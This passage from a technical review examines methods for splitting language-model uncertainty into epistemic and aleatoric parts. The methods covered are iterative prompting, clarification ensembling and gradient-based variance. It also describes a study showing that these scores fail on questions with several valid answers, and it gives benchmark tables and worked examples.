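where q(y₂) is the average of q(y₂|y₁) over first answers. Suppose a model gives two answers 50% each. If seeing one of them in the prompt doesn't change these probabilities, the score is 0. If it raises the probability of that answer to 90%, the score is 0.368 nats.

The score is justified because separate correct answers to a question should be independent, so any dependence between the model's answers is an error. The divergence from the model's joint forecast to any forecast with independent answers, including the correct one, is at least the mutual information, so the score is a lower bound on the model's error.

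The mutual information between two answers would also be a lower bound on the epistemic term if the model updated on an answer in the prompt as a Bayesian updates on a new label. For example, if two equally plausible models predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the mutual information between two labels is 0.222, while the epistemic term is 0.368.

A language model may not treat the prompt that way. If it tends to repeat any answer it is shown, its score will be high even when it has learned the right probabilities. If it always gives the same wrong answer, its score will be 0. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) test the method in *The Illusion of Certainty* and consider its assumptions unrealistic, based on research into how models handle conflicts between the prompt and what they learned in training.

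### Clarifying the question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, vary the question instead of the model. A language model writes several clarifications C of a question X, such as "This country refers to the US" for "Who is the president of this country?" The main model then answers each clarified version, and the entropy of the averaged prediction splits as before:

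H[Y|X] = I(Y;C|X) + E H[Y|X,C].

The terms now have the opposite roles. Disagreement between versions comes from the question's ambiguity, so the mutual information is the aleatoric part. The average entropy that remains after clarification estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a question has two clarifications, each naming a different country. If the model is certain of a different president for each, the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, and all of it counts as aleatoric. If the model instead splits its probability evenly between two names for each country, with four names in all, the total is 1.386 nats, and half counts as epistemic.

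Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the second term measures ignorance only if unclear wording is the sole source of ambiguity. "Name one colour in the German flag" is clear but has three correct answers. If a model gives each answer a probability of one third, its entropy is 1.099 nats. Clarifying the question would not remove any of this entropy, so the method would count all of it as ignorance.

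The method was tested on a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The table shows AUROCs for detecting wrong answers on Natural Questions (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and for detecting ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. Each test used 200 questions.

| Method | Wrong answers, Natural Questions | Wrong answers, GSM8K | Ambiguous questions, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| semantic entropy | 0.638 | 0.882 | 0.549 |
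| asking the model how confident it is | 0.704 | 0.581 | 0.550 |
| varying the worked examples in the prompt | 0.697 | 0.883 | 0.536 |
| clarifying the question | 0.723 | 0.897 | 0.717 |

Clarification was clearly the best way to detect ambiguity. Its AUROC rose to 0.898 when humans wrote the clarifications, so the generated clarifications caused much of the remaining error. The two tests on wrong answers used total uncertainty, so they don't show whether the estimate of epistemic uncertainty works on its own.

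Varying the worked examples in the prompt was meant to imitate an ensemble of models. The resulting aleatoric term averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and unambiguous questions, so this method seems a poor substitute for sampling from a posterior.

### Gradients of a single model

In March 2026, Grünefeld and colleagues proposed estimating how much a prediction would vary across plausible models from its sensitivity to small changes in the parameters. If g is the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to the parameters, and Σ is the posterior covariance of the parameters, then

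Var[p(y|x,θ)] ≈ gᵀΣg.

Nobody can compute the parameter covariance Σ for a large language model, so the method assumes that the parameters vary independently with the same variance σ². The estimate then becomes σ²‖g‖², which takes a single backward pass to compute. For an answer of several tokens, g is the gradient of the average token probability.

This gives the epistemic part of the variance split, not the mutual information. Since σ² is unknown, the score has no absolute scale. We can use it to rank one model's answers, but not to find what share of the uncertainty is epistemic or to compare scores from different models.

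On small synthetic classification problems, the estimate's rank correlation with a much more accurate one ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Grünefeld and colleagues then used the estimate to detect wrong answers from four open language models (two Llama models, an OLMo model and Phi-4). TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions.

| Score | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
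| asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| aleatoric part of the variance | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| epistemic part (gradient) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| both parts combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The epistemic part performed close to chance on trivia. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model can be as confident in wrong facts as in right ones. Confident errors are hard to find with the formula because the gradient of a probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1. In a two-class model with one logit as its only parameter, the squared gradient is about 640 times smaller at 99% than at 50%.

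In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) apply the estimate to each token a model generates on the way to an answer. They train a classifier on the resulting curves to predict whether the final answer is correct. Its AUROC reached 0.807 on GSM8K, but for some models it was close to chance on a set of logic puzzles. Curves based on the epistemic estimate were slightly less useful than those based on aleatoric estimates. The five models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

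They write that they use variance because mutual information has no tractable estimator for models of this size. This claim is too strong for fine-tuned models, since Balabanov and Linander estimate mutual information with adapters, but it is fair for uncertainty about the whole pretrained model.

### Questions with several valid answers

Tomov and colleagues tested whether such scores still work when a question has several correct answers. For this they needed to know how probable each answer should be. They started from AmbigQA and from *MAQA* (2024), a set of questions with multiple answers, and estimated the probabilities as follows:

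1. Use GPT-4.1 mini to rewrite each question so that it requests exactly one answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"
2. Extract keywords from the question and search English Wikipedia for passages that contain them together with each valid answer.
3. Use another language model to check that the passage really states the fact.
4. Discard the question if any valid answer has a count of 0. Otherwise, divide each count by the total.

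For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 35%, 36% and 29%. The final sets had 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

They define a model's true epistemic uncertainty as the divergence KL(p*‖p) from its prediction p to this reference distribution p*. Alamri and colleagues call this grounding, but "mismatch" is a clearer name here because it is the model's actual error.

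Tomov and colleagues ran their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each in a base version and an instruct version (further trained to follow instructions). They tested semantic entropy, iterative prompting (the method that repeats the question) and two other scores based on a model's outputs. The first is 1 minus the probability of the most likely answer. The second, called SAR, weights words and answers by their relevance to the meaning. They also trained probes, small models that predict the mismatch from a network's internal activations. To compute mutual information, they treated the three language models as an ensemble and compared their probabilities for each meaning.

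The table shows the lowest and highest results across models. Each figure is the probability that a score correctly ranks two questions by mismatch, so 0.5 is chance level, as with AUROC.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| 1 minus highest answer probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
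| iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| neural network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| mutual information of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Mutual information did well on trivia but no better than chance on MAQA. Iterative prompting also failed on MAQA, although it was designed for questions with several answers. Results were somewhat better on AmbigQA, where many questions have almost no ambiguity. The scores performed worse as ambiguity increased, and on the most ambiguous questions many tended to be higher where the mismatch was lower.

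### Why questions with one answer hide the problem

If a question has only one right answer, the mismatch is −log p(right answer). A model that spreads its probability over several answers can't assign much to the right one, so high entropy guarantees a substantial mismatch. For example, if it assigns 50% to each of two answers, the mismatch is at least 0.693 nats. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a small mismatch, but Tomov and colleagues prove that confident errors must be rare if the model is often confident and its average loss is low. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so high mutual information also implies a substantial mismatch.

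A score can therefore do well on such questions without separating ignorance from ambiguity. The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several valid answers. The following example uses three invented models and the fire triangle question. As in the experiments, a valid answer that the models never give is assigned a probability of 1%.

| What the three models predict | Entropy of the average | Mutual information | Mismatch of the average |
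|---|---|---|---|
| each gives the reference probabilities | 1.093 | 0 | 0 |
| one is certain of heat, one of fuel, one of oxygen | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.006 |
| all are certain of heat | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |

Entropy is lowest where the mismatch is greatest. Mutual information correctly describes the models in the first row but doesn't distinguish them from those in the last. It is at its maximum in the second row, although the models' errors almost cancel out in the average.

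Tomov and colleagues conclude that neither kind of score can reliably separate the two sources of uncertainty. They prove that mutual information can be high even when there is no mismatch, but not that it is uninformative in general. Mutual information is the average divergence from each plausible model's prediction to the averaged prediction. If the true distribution is one of those models, and the posterior gives the right probability of each, it equals the expected mismatch. The result on MAQA is therefore strong evidence that three separately developed language models are a poor substitute for a posterior, but weaker evidence against the decomposition itself.

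The reference probabilities are also open to question. A model that always answers "heat" has a large mismatch but never gives a wrong answer. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown language models would reproduce these frequencies with unlimited data. When they allowed for error in the counts, the scores generally did slightly worse, so noisy counts alone probably don't explain the failure. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) uses a benchmark whose true uncertainty is known exactly, so the probabilities don't have to be estimated.

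Other studies found a similar problem when they measured whether answers were correct. In *MAQA*, the AUROC of existing methods fell when questions had several answers, and it fell more on MAQA's own world-knowledge questions than on AmbigQA. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that when a question has several valid answers, the uncertainty of correct responses rises until it overlaps with that of incorrect ones. When a question is unclear, however, the model often settles on one interpretation and its uncertainty stays low.

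### Do the results apply to current models?

The experiments described here used only models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest model in Tomov and colleagues' tests of the scores was Gemma 3 27B.

The comparison of model sizes gives little reason to expect larger models to solve the problem. The result for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA between the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Small models often don't know the answers and produce arbitrary ones, so their entropy is high where their mismatch is high. Larger models have learned more of the valid answers, so more of their entropy reflects real ambiguity.

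Training a model to follow instructions creates another difficulty, because the instruct versions had almost no entropy on most questions, even those with several valid answers. If a model gives the same answer every time, sampling can't show whether it has learned a fact or is repeating a mistake. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* makes this objection to current methods in general, arguing that they measure consistency rather than correctness.

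*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* proposes replacing the two-part split with a three-part one: uncertainty from ambiguous prompts, gaps in knowledge and random sampling. Tomov and colleagues recommend training models to represent their uncertainty, because all the methods they tested are meant to extract it from models that were never trained to represent it.
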